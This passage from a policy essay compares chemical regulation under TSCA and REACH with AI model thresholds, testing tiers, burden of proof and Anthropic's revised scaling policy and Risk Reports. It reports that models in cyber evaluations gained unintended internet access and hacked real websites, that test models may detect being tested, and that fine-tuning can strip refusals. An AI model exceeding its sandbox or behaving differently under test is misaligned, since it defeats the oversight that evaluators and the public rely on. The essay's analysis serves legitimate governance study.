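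EPA has also accepted that some chemicals need a full review even when they are made in small volumes. Its low volume exemption offers a shorter review for chemicals made in amounts of 10,000 kilograms a year or less. In December 2024 it closed this exemption to new PFAS and to other persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic chemicals (EPA's *Updates to New Chemicals Regulations under the Toxic Substances Control Act*). The Environmental Defense Fund had said the proposed changes were improvements but fell far short of what was needed to make new chemicals safe.

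The reply about unknown potency is only partly convincing, because an assessor can estimate potency roughly from structure. A regulator could divide a chemical's volume by the daily limit for its class and base the trigger on the result. The five tonnes and the 100 tonnes would then count equally. Some potent chemicals would still fall below the trigger, because structure is an unreliable guide to potency, but fewer than with a trigger based on volume alone.

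### Training compute

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) ask developers to estimate the total before the main training run, and to notify the Commission within two weeks if the estimate exceeds that threshold.

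The developer may argue that its model is less capable than one would expect from its compute, for example by sending benchmark results. It must provide the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. The Commission won't exempt a powerful model on the grounds that safeguards make it safe enough. It can also designate a model that falls below the threshold if it judges the model's capabilities or impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

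California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Executive Order 14409 uses a classified measurement of cyber capabilities instead of compute.

For many language models, a developer can estimate compute with a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

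Here *P* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model, and *D* is the number of tokens, the words and pieces of words it trains on. The factor of six comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵

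This model is well over the EU's threshold, even with the 30% error the Commission allows, which would put the true figure between about 2.5 and 4.7 × 10²⁵. But it is below California's threshold of 10²⁶. Its developer would have to train it on about 42 trillion tokens to reach that.

The Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but prefers it for now because developers can estimate it fairly easily. The case for tonnage is much the same, and both measures can miss products that are potent in small amounts. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. If the amount needed falls by two-thirds each year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. In three years it will take about 3.7 × 10²⁴, which is below the EU's threshold.

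Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, can lower the figure further. Suppose a rival company trains a model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, one trillion of which were generated by the 400-billion-parameter model. The training takes 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Generating the trillion tokens takes another 0.8 × 10²⁴, which count toward the total unless the text is public. The total is about a quarter of the EU's threshold, because the Commission doesn't count the compute used to train the larger model. The small model might still have picked up some of the larger one's more dangerous skills.

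A fixed threshold also catches more ordinary models as computing gets cheaper. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass 10²⁵ within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. Raising the threshold would exclude ordinary models, but the Commission would then depend more on its power to designate dangerous models below it.

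### The one-third rule

A company that changes someone else's model may make it more dangerous. The Commission treats such a company as the provider of a new model, with its own duties, if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The rough threshold for the change is a third of the compute the original developer used.

For the 400-billion-parameter model, a third is 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, enough to train it on another five trillion tokens. Fine-tuning jobs are usually far smaller. One that used 100 million tokens would take 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations, one 50,000th of what the rule requires. Yet a job of that size or smaller can remove much of a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests.

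A company that doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it uses a third of the legal threshold instead, about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk. For the example model, this limit is stricter than a third of the actual training compute, so the company has some reason to find out the actual figure.

The Commission concedes in its guidelines that few modifications may currently meet the criterion, which it describes as "primarily forward-looking". Its *General FAQ* presents the high bar as a benefit, since it lets most developers build on existing models without extra duties. That is a reasonable aim for the many harmless modifications, but compute is a worse guide to the danger of a modification than to that of a whole model, because the amount of training matters less than what the company trains the model to do.

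The Commission treats any change the original developer makes to a model after the main training run as part of the same model's life. Even a large update doesn't create a new model, but the developer has to keep assessing the risks throughout that life.

### When companies reassess their own models

Some developers have used both compute and time as triggers. Anthropic's first scaling policy, in 2023, called for new evaluations at least every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that also accounts for better training methods. Google DeepMind's first framework, in 2024, aimed for evaluations after every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning.

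Anthropic found that three months between rounds of testing was too short. It finished one round three days late to allow more time for elicitation, and in October 2024 it lengthened the interval to six months so that testers would not have to rush (Anthropic, 2026). Since February 2026 its policy has centred on Risk Reports, which cover all its deployed models together. A revision in May refined how it updates an individual model's risk assessment between reports.

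A trigger can also depend on how people will use a model. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to every frontier model the company plans to release, and to an older model if the company changes the conditions of its use enough to make the earlier assessment out of date. Publishing the weights or letting customers fine-tune the model could be such a change. It would increase exposure while the model's compute and capabilities stayed the same.

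### The tiers of AI testing

AI evaluators also have cheap and expensive tests. The cheapest are automated benchmarks, in which a program gives the model hundreds of questions or tasks and scores the answers. Once a benchmark exists, testers can run it on every new model and each unfinished version in hours or days.

Expert red teaming costs more. Specialists in fields such as virology or computer security spend days or weeks trying to get dangerous help from the model, changing their approach as they learn what works. They can notice errors that an answer key doesn't cover, but the results depend on who the experts are and how long they have.

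The most expensive tier is a trial comparing novices who have the model's help with novices who don't. The smaller the difference between the groups, the more people it takes to detect. If 20% of unaided novices succeed and the model doubles that to 40%, testers need about 80 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of a statistically significant result. If the model raises the success rate only to 30%, they need about 290 in each group. A laboratory task may take each volunteer weeks, so a trial can last months.

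A developer with all three kinds of test can copy the toxicologist's method. A model that does badly on biology questions might need no further testing. The virologists would test one that does well, and only a model that worried them would go on to a trial. This works only if a bad score on the questions is good evidence that the model can't help someone make a weapon. A benchmark of textbook questions may miss practical skills, such as working out why a cell culture has died.

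### When every model passes the cheap test

Suppose 95% of dangerous models pass a quick benchmark and only 20% of harmless ones do. A model that fails is then probably harmless, so the developer can save the expensive tests for the models that pass. If models improve until all of them pass, the benchmark is saturated, meaning it no longer separates dangerous models from harmless ones, and every model needs the next tier of tests.

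Claude Mythos Preview's perfect score on a public hacking benchmark is one example. Another comes from the evaluation nonprofit METR, whose tasks were too easy in early 2026 to measure the best models precisely. METR expresses ability as a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast in January that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year.

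Evaluators can write harder tests, but each harder set costs more, partly because skilled people have to attempt the tasks too. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates the cost of 50 new tasks of 32 hours each. Having two people attempt each task would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting the cost of writing the tasks. Tests this expensive no longer fit well in the cheap tier. METR has since built harder tasks, on which public models have reached time horizons of up to 27 hours.

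Developers may also fall back on judgement. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that confidently ruling out its threshold for automated AI research was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. The current threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is hard to turn into a quick test. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automated research. The policy has no equivalent of the lower tier in toxicity testing, but it acknowledges that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with milder requirements.

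### What an exposure trigger would look like

Tonnage and training compute both have legal thresholds, but tonnage is a rough measure of exposure, since more of a chemical usually means more of it reaches people, while compute is a rough measure of capability, and so of hazard. A model that took 10²⁶ operations to train has the same training compute whether a billion people use it or nobody does. The closest chemical counterpart to compute is a structural alert, which is also available before any testing.

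The AI Act contains a little-noticed exposure trigger. When the Commission decides whether to designate a model below the compute threshold, it can consider how many people use the model. The act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once it is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

The number of users matters for deliberate misuse as well as for accidents. Suppose that one user in a million would seriously try to use a model for an attack. The chance of having at least one such user is about 1% among 10,000 users and 63% among a million. The one-in-a-million figure is invented, and careful vetting of a small group would lower its risk further, but the calculation shows why a gradual release can allow time for more tests.

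The number of users is an imperfect measure of exposure. One customer can run thousands of copies of a model at once, so the amount of text the model generates may be a better equivalent of tonnage, and developers already record it for billing. Exposure also depends on what the model can reach. An agent with access to a company's payment system or a power station's controls creates more exposure than a chatbot with the same number of users. A developer that uses a powerful model only for its own research has no customers, but Helen Toner and others worry about that kind of use. Nobody can count the users of an open model, so an exposure trigger would have to place the model in the top band as soon as its weights are released.

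EPA's production limits suggest one way to use such a figure. A developer could offer a new model to a limited number of customers and expand only after it had submitted the results of, say, a trial with novices. Anthropic released Mythos Preview to a limited group, but no regulator had set a number of users above which the company had to do further testing. Such a limit would still need to depend on hazard as well as volume, because it would waste effort on a weak model, however many people used it.

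### Slow tests and fast models

Chemical regulators can wait two years for a cancer study because the chemical will be the same when it ends. AI evaluators have much less time. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported for METR that time horizons on its largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months. If that rate held, the best models' horizon would grow by these amounts during the steps of a chemical review:

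| Step | Length | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 28-day animal study | 28 days | 1.2 times |
| 90-day animal study | 90 days | 1.8 times |
| ECHA's limit for drafting a decision on a testing proposal | 180 days | 3.1 times |
| EPA's average review of a new chemical | about 500 days | 24 times |
| Two-year cancer study | 2 years | about 100 times |

The figures for animal studies cover only the dosing, so a full study, with analysis and a report, takes longer. If the trend continued for two years, the horizon would grow from 27 hours to about 2,700, which is more than a working year, but nobody knows whether it will continue that long.

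Several people have questioned how well time horizons measure ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks that take people about two to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, so the problem affects comparisons with older models more than the recent trend.

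*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A regulator could therefore rely more on the doubling time than on a time-horizon threshold of, say, exactly 40 hours.

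A more serious objection is that benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the estimated task length is 33 times what OpenAI's data support and 41 times what Google's data support. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. But even if the true doubling time were twice as long as estimated, the horizon would still grow about tenfold during a two-year animal study, so the comparison with such studies would still hold.

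A developer can allow for slow tests by setting the trigger early. If a test takes *T* months and ability doubles every *D* months, the trigger has to be at or below:

trigger level = dangerous level ÷ 2^(T/D)

With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a three-month trial needs a trigger at a little over half the dangerous level, and a year-long trial needs one at a tenth of it. The formula assumes that someone knows the dangerous level and that the relevant ability, which might be in biology, grows as steadily as the time horizon for software. Anthropic's early policy included such a margin, a sixfold buffer in compute, but in 2024 the company reported that its evaluations in one area had not been designed to establish that buffer. The company could not predict it confidently with its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates.

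Compute has an advantage over any benchmark as a trigger for further testing, because a developer can estimate it before the model exists. Under the AI Act, a developer can notify the Commission before the main training run starts, and training a frontier model generally takes months. Evaluators could use those months to write harder tasks and recruit volunteers for a trial, so that the slow tests can begin as soon as the model is ready.

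## Who should bear the doubt when tests are inconclusive

Suppose a developer has a model ready to release. In a trial, novices who had the model's help did somewhat better than those who didn't, but the difference could be due to chance. A larger trial would take months, and by then the developer will have a stronger model. Somebody has to decide now whether to release it, knowing that the decision may be wrong.

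Lawyers split the burden of proof into two parts. The burden of production is the duty to come forward with evidence. The burden of persuasion falls on whoever loses if the evidence settles nothing. A law can place the two on different parties, and the rules for chemicals and AI models combine them in several ways:

| Rule | Who produces the evidence | What happens if it is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
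| REACH | The company | The company usually keeps selling while ECHA asks for more |
| TSCA before 2016 | The company handed over what it had, and EPA predicted the rest | The company could start when time ran out, unless EPA had stepped in |
| TSCA since 2016 | As before | The company waits, then usually sells under limits |
| California's SB 53 | The developer | The developer decides |
| Executive Order 14409 | The government, if the developer volunteers its model | The developer decides |

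REACH requires far more data than TSCA, yet German auditors found many poor dossiers for substances already on the market. A strict duty to produce evidence does little for the public if producers lose nothing while the evidence is inconclusive. But a company that loses money while the doubt lasts has a reason to run tests that no law requires, provided that good results would lift the limits.

### A rule for acting on a probability

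A regulator can make two kinds of mistake. It can restrict a harmless product, at a cost of *Cf*, or allow a dangerous one, at a cost of *Cm*. If *p* is the probability that the product is dangerous, the expected costs are:

cost of restricting = (1 − p) × Cf

cost of allowing = p × Cm

Restricting is the cheaper choice when:

p > Cf ÷ (Cf + Cm)

If missing a danger and restricting a safe product are equally harmful, the regulator should restrict only products that are more likely than not to be dangerous. If missing a danger is 50 times as harmful, the regulator should restrict any product whose probability of being dangerous is above 1/51, or about 2%. At 200 times, the threshold is about 0.5%.

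All the numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose that 5% of new models are dangerous in some particular way, and that a test catches 80% of the dangerous ones but also flags 10% of the safe ones. For 1,000 models, the results would be:

| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Clean | 10 | 855 | 865 |

Of the 865 models with a clean result, ten are dangerous, or about 1.2%. If a miss does 50 times as much harm as a needless restriction, the regulator should restrict a model only when its chance of being dangerous is above about 2%, so it should clear this one. If a miss does 200 times as much harm, the threshold falls to about 0.5%, and the regulator should restrict the same model. The decision changes at a ratio of about 86. Two people who agree about the test can therefore disagree about the release because they weigh these harms differently.

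They may also start from different estimates of how many new models are dangerous. Someone who starts at 1% would put the risk after a clean result at 0.2% and clear the model at either ratio. Someone who starts at 20% would put the risk after the same result at 5% and would not clear the model at either ratio.

Better testing can settle some of these disputes. At the 200-to-1 ratio, a clean result would be enough if the test caught about 92% of dangerous models instead of 80%. Alternatively, adding a second test, as good as the original and independent of it, would leave about 770 models with two clean results, of which two (0.3%) would be dangerous. But two tests of the same model are rarely independent. If the testers fail to draw out its full abilities, or the model detects that it is being tested, both results may be wrong for the same reason.

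The rule also shows why it matters who decides. The developer loses the most from a needless restriction, but most of the harm from a missed danger falls on strangers. A developer that expects to bear only a tenth of that harm would treat a ratio of 200 as if it were 20, and would release any model with less than a 4.8% chance of being dangerous. Officials have the opposite bias if the public blames them for disasters but not for delays.

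Suppose the regulator has a third choice, a limited release that carries a tenth of the burden of a full restriction and prevents nine-tenths of the harm. At the 50-to-1 ratio, those limits are worth imposing on any model with more than about a 0.2% chance of being dangerous. The model with the clean result should therefore be released under limits rather than banned. In this example, limits also have the lowest expected loss of the three choices at the 200-to-1 ratio, which is much of the case for EPA's consent orders.

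The rule is least useful for the worst harms. If failing to restrict a dangerous model would do a million times as much harm as a needless restriction, the threshold for restricting a model is a one-in-a-million chance that it is dangerous. No existing test could bring a model's probability below that, so every model would be restricted. People who reject that conclusion have to dispute either the estimated ratio of harms or the probability assigned before testing.

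### What TSCA's rule has produced

In 2005 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on EPA's reviews of new chemicals under TSCA. EPA estimated that only about 15% of premanufacture notices included health or safety test data. Companies had submitted some 32,000 new chemicals since 1979, and EPA had acted to reduce the risks of about 3,500 of them, or 11%. These figures don't show how many of the others EPA had good reason to think harmless and how many it knew too little about to restrict.

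In 2016 Congress made companies bear much of the doubt, and by Bergeson and Engler's count the share of new chemicals that EPA restricts rose from about 24% to 85%. Their 24% is higher than GAO's figure, presumably because they counted differently or over different years, but the increase is large from either starting figure.

Congress also shifted the burden of EPA's delays onto companies, which now wait longer when the agency is overworked. Before the change, more chemicals went unexamined instead. The queue grew almost immediately, reaching more than 600 notices by January 2017, about twice the usual number. EPA announced that August that it had brought the queue back to normal.

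EPA continued to miss deadlines. GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) found that EPA typically met the 90-day deadline less than 10% of the time for reviews it completed from 2017 to 2022. EPA had struggled to recruit and develop the staff it needed. GAO also found that since 2016 EPA had missed most of its deadlines for reviewing both new chemicals and those already on the market. EPA's chemicals work is on GAO's High-Risk List of government programs that need broad change.

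None of these figures measures whether people are safer. More chemicals now carry conditions, but nobody has counted the illnesses those conditions prevented, and the plant under the GenX order went eight years without an inspection.

### The complaint about delay

Chemical companies object that a review meant to take 90 days now takes about 500 on average. A hypothetical company that expects to earn $3 million a year from a new chemical would lose about $3.4 million over the extra 410 days. That would pay for a rodent cancer study in some cases, but nobody learns anything about the chemical while the notice is in a queue. The delay therefore adds to the cost of a needless restriction without reducing the chance of a missed danger.

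The delay is also hard to plan for. A manufacturer that wants a new ingredient for next year's product may choose a different one if the supplier can't say when EPA will finish its review. A company with hundreds of products can wait more easily than a start-up with one.

When GAO returned to the subject in January 2025, it interviewed 19 manufacturers that had submitted notices between October 2021 and April 2024. GAO chose the notices at random, but the sample was too small to represent all manufacturers. *Watchdog pins blame on EPA for chemical review delays* (Borst, 2025) reports that GAO agreed with the manufacturers that the main cause of the delays was the lack of a standardized review process. EPA had blamed shortages of staff and money.

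EPA had drafted an improvement plan the previous summer, but GAO's *EPA's New Chemicals Program Could Improve Safety if Better Managed* points out that EPA did not consult manufacturers about it and did not identify the resources the plan would need. EPA agreed with GAO's recommendation to manage the program better. But Michal Freedhoff, who then ran EPA's chemical safety office, replied that even "robust strategic plans" would be useless without the resources to carry them out, Manufacturing Dive reports. EPA had asked for $131.9 million and about 452 full-time staff for its TSCA work in fiscal 2025.

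Both explanations are plausible, and hiring more staff would not fix inconsistency among reviewers. Companies also cause some of the delay by asking EPA to suspend reviews. But the complaint is fair to the extent that companies are waiting for an official to start their reviews. If a law makes producers wait when the evidence is unclear, the agency needs to be able to finish its reviews. Otherwise, companies will also have to wait because of the agency's shortages.

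### Pressure on EPA's scientists

A backlog also affects the people who write the assessments. Several scientists in EPA's new-chemicals division complained that managers had pressed them to work faster and to play down or remove evidence of harm. In September 2024 EPA's inspector general concluded that managers had retaliated against three of them for raising concerns, for example by giving them poorer performance ratings. Most of this happened during the first Trump administration.

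The inspector general's office had already found in a 2023 audit that the program lacked complete guidance for making its decisions consistently and openly. This gap matters most when the data are ambiguous, as they were in the GenX rat study. Without written rules for such cases, a manager who wants to clear a backlog can easily overrule a worried scientist.

Since 2016, a scientist who reports doubt about a chemical can delay it or bring limits on its use. Congress intended this, but it also gives companies and managers a reason to want scientists to report less doubt. An AI company that has promised costly safeguards for models above some threshold has a similar reason to want its own testers to report that a model is below it.

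### Two chemicals for making semiconductors

A lawsuit from August 2026 concerns this kind of doubt. CHIPS Communities United and the Sierra Club asked the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, to review two consent orders that let companies make and use new chemicals for semiconductor manufacturing. Bergeson (2026), in *NGOs Challenge EPA Approval of Two New Chemicals*, quotes Earthjustice, an environmental law group, as saying EPA had identified possible "cancer, neurological harm, and even sudden death". According to Earthjustice, EPA also said it lacked the information to calculate the risks.

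The orders require the companies to stop making the chemicals after a set time unless they, or an industry consortium, have sent EPA the results of certain tests. The consortium is for makers of photoacid generators, which release acid where light strikes them, which helps print circuit patterns on a chip. A time limit is easier for outsiders to follow than the secret production volumes in the GenX order, but it doesn't limit how much of a chemical a company can make before the results arrive.

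TSCA allows EPA to limit a chemical by order when information is lacking, but the limits still have to protect against an unreasonable risk. EPA can argue that limits on exposure protect people however toxic the chemical is, which is true if workers have almost no contact with it. That argument is weaker if the safe dose might be so low that even small leaks would be harmful. When nobody can calculate the risk, it is hard for anyone to show that a given set of limits is enough.

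Congress is considering changes to TSCA. Republicans on the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee began pushing for an overhaul in March 2026, and the Senate had not passed one by August. That month, more than 30 scientists, health professionals and advocates from Project TENDR, a group that works on chemicals that may harm children's brains, wrote to the committee. They urged senators not to weaken TSCA and complained that scientific and health voices were being sidelined, according to SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026). The record of a House hearing on TSCA includes both of GAO's reports and testimony from the Environmental Defense Fund (U.S. House of Representatives).

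The effect of any bill that sets firmer deadlines depends largely on what happens when EPA misses one. If the company may start production, the public bears the doubt again, as it did before 2016. If the company still has to wait, a shorter deadline helps only if EPA has the staff to meet it. Congress could also let the company start under standard limits until EPA decides, which would divide the burden between the company and the public.

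### The precautionary decisions of 2025

AI developers began to face the same problem seriously in 2025. Anthropic's policy at the time required stronger safeguards, called ASL-3, for a model that could significantly help someone with a basic technical education make a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May, it had not shown that the model could give this much help, but it could no longer rule that out, as it had for earlier models. In one trial, people planning how to obtain a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high with the model's help as with the internet alone. Anthropic considered this result close enough to worrying that it applied the ASL-3 safeguards anyway.

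In July OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer for its user. OpenAI's threshold for "High" capability was whether a model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent met this threshold, but it treated the agent as High and added the corresponding safeguards.

In both cases the company resolved the doubt against itself, as TSCA has required EPA to do to chemical companies since 2016. This was probably not too painful because the main safeguard was a set of classifiers that block only a narrow range of dangerous questions about biology and chemistry. Some researchers with legitimate questions get refusals, but most customers never notice. Under the decision rule, even a small probability of danger justifies a restriction that disrupts so little. Anthropic later described the burden of ASL-3 on the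 company as reasonable, but warned that the burden of safeguards for more capable models might not be.

### Version 3 of Anthropic's policy

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0. Under the old policy's if-then commitments, the company was to pause development and release if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would also give it evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act.

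Anthropic explained the change by writing that models had clearly approached some thresholds, but no one could say whether they had passed them. It called this a "zone of ambiguity" and gave biology as the example. Its models now pass most of the quick tests, so the company can't argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing them doesn't show that the risk is high, either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were also ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

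Two other reasons had less to do with evidence. Governments had become more interested in competition and growth than in AI safety, and some of the safeguards for later levels might be impossible for one company to put in place. Anthropic cites a RAND report that describes securing a model's weights against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic will keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 for biological and chemical weapons, but most of the harder measures are now recommendations. Under these recommendations, every frontier developer should make a "strong argument" at each threshold that its models won't make a catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic does not commit to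 meeting that standard alone.

In place of the old commitments, the company publishes a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and a Risk Report every three to six months. If it decides to proceed largely on the grounds that its models add little to risks that other companies already create, the report needs approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps govern the company.

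On paper, the old policy made Anthropic bear the doubt, because a model that might be too dangerous would have had to wait for safeguards. Under the new policy, Anthropic has to explain its reasoning but can usually go ahead. An April revision made explicit that the company may still pause whenever it sees fit.

### Whether the rewrite was justified

Anthropic's main defence is that a pause by one company might not make anyone safer. If careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections determine how fast the field moves, and the careful ones can no longer do safety research on the best models. Under the decision rule, this lowers the benefit of a restriction. If a competitor will release an equally dangerous model next month, withholding a model prevents only a month's harm. The argument weakens as a company's lead over its rivals grows, and the new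 policy promises more when the company has a clear lead.

An obvious weakness of this argument is that every AI developer can make it about the others. EPA usually prevents this among chemical companies by extending one company's limits to its competitors.

Williams and Freund add a second defence in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research group GovAI. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive measures or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. The company may report more honestly when doing so carries no automatic penalty. They also point out that the old promise was weaker than it looked, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards.

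*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* is Karnofsky's (2026) personal defence of the policy, whose development he led. He similarly writes that Anthropic could always revise its commitments, although people easily got the impression that it was "binding ourselves to the mast".

Williams and Freund at first criticised Anthropic's rewrite of its framework, particularly for dropping the pause. They think dropping it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have shown the world that the company took the danger seriously, whereas few people may react to a report that finds high risk and then justifies the release. They also worry that some of the 11 other companies with similar frameworks will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own. They came to view it more favourably overall because they prefer an honest account of the constraints to a promise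 that the company would not keep.

The blogger thezvi is much harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that fixed levels were meant to bind the company, so that it would have to follow the rule when doing so became burdensome or admit that it had not. The new policy sets no fixed requirement that a model must meet before release. Anthropic promises a strong argument and then judges for itself whether the argument is strong, and a company that badly wants to release a model can always convince itself that it is. Even readers who trust Anthropic to judge fairly may not want OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI to do the same.

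Anthropic partly agrees. Its policy says that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their models are safe and whether those arguments are adequate. The two sides disagree about what a company should do until such a body exists. The critics seem right that the rewrite moved risk from the company to the public. But the defenders may also be right that the company would not have kept the old promise once it became expensive. If so, the public was already bearing that risk without knowing it.

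An early Risk Report gave the critics some support. In February Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development as very low. The evaluation group METR, which had access to some unpublished material, found in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. This finding doesn't mean that the risk was high, but if Anthropic had needed an outside reviewer's agreement before going ahead, it would have had to do more work.

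### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic published its next full report on August 14, covering events up to July 15. Its ratings had risen, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) and the commentary by thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describe:

| Catastrophic risk from | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned models in high-stakes settings | Very low | Low |
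| Automated AI research | Very low | Low, with less confidence than before |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Very low, since corrected to low | Low, but not negligible |

A model is misaligned, roughly, if it pursues aims that its developer and other reasonable people would object to. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues, among other things, that the company's models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, and that the company would very probably have noticed if serious misalignment were widespread. Anthropic thought its arguments still supported a risk rating of "very low", but it chose "low" because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. It again resolved a doubt against itself, though a higher rating doesn't oblige it to restrict anything.

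thezvi doubts the claim that Anthropic would notice. In its cybersecurity evaluations, the company had overlooked 141,006 cases in which a model had unintended access to the open internet, including three incidents in which the model hacked real websites. It found them only in a large review prompted by events at OpenAI.

The correction to the weapons rating shows how a precaution can fail. Anthropic adopted classifiers in May 2025 because it could not rule out the danger, but until April 2026 they did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access, and they exchanged some 133 million messages and replies with the models. A setting meant for internal use had turned off the blocking and the logging. Many of the firms that supplied the contractors could not have screened out even a low-skilled attacker.

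Anthropic then had another model search the conversations, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. Most came from the company's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and a sample of 30 others and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world danger, but thinks other, similar gaps are now more likely to exist. EPA had a comparable surprise with GenX, but the public learned of that problem from local news reports, whereas Anthropic disclosed its own failure.

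The company had also changed the threshold for novel weapons. In February it covered models that could "significantly help" capable groups to create weapons far worse than past catastrophes. It now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to The Next Web, the August report says that Anthropic's models may give such groups significant help but do not meet the new threshold. Anthropic says the new wording more closely tracks the danger it is concerned about. That may be fair, since a model can speed up an expert's work without replacing the expert. But the same evidence might have met the February threshold. thezvi welcomes the reports and thinks the company's recent release decisions have been good, but argues that a developer should need much stronger reasons to relax a rule when a model is about to trigger it.

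Outside review could supply some of the missing discipline, depending on its terms. Since April the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request a review of a Risk Report, but it did not request one in August. METR reviewed the misalignment section in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, though it redacted nothing. A reviewer working only from the report can find a bad argument in it but can't easily discover that a classifier is switched off.

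Anthropic's confidential proposal for the law, which Politico obtained and which became public in October, would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Such a minimum would keep officials from blocking models over trivial dangers, but a law also has to specify how likely the harm must be. A 1.2% chance of $1 billion in damage has an expected cost of about $12 million, so the government should block the model if a needless restriction would cost $5 million, but not if it would cost $20 million.

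## Whether a finding made before release stays true

People may use a product for thirty years after a regulator clears it. A finding about a chemical can last that long because the molecule doesn't change. Benzene made this year damages bone marrow in the same way as benzene made in 1950, so a sound study of it stays useful.

People find new uses for a chemical, and scientists learn more about what it does. EPA handles new uses mainly through significant new use rules, which require a company to go through another review. It relies largely on companies to report what they learn about a chemical's effects.

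### The duty to report new evidence

Section 8(e) of TSCA requires any company that makes, processes or distributes a chemical to tell EPA immediately if it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that the chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment. In practice EPA generally allows 30 days, and much less for emergencies such as a serious spill. A company doesn't have to report information it knows EPA already has.

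One animal study that finds birth defects can be enough to trigger the duty, even if the company isn't certain and the chemical hasn't hurt anyone. The duty also covers older chemicals that never went through a new-chemical review, such as PFOA, the PFAS that GenX was meant to replace.

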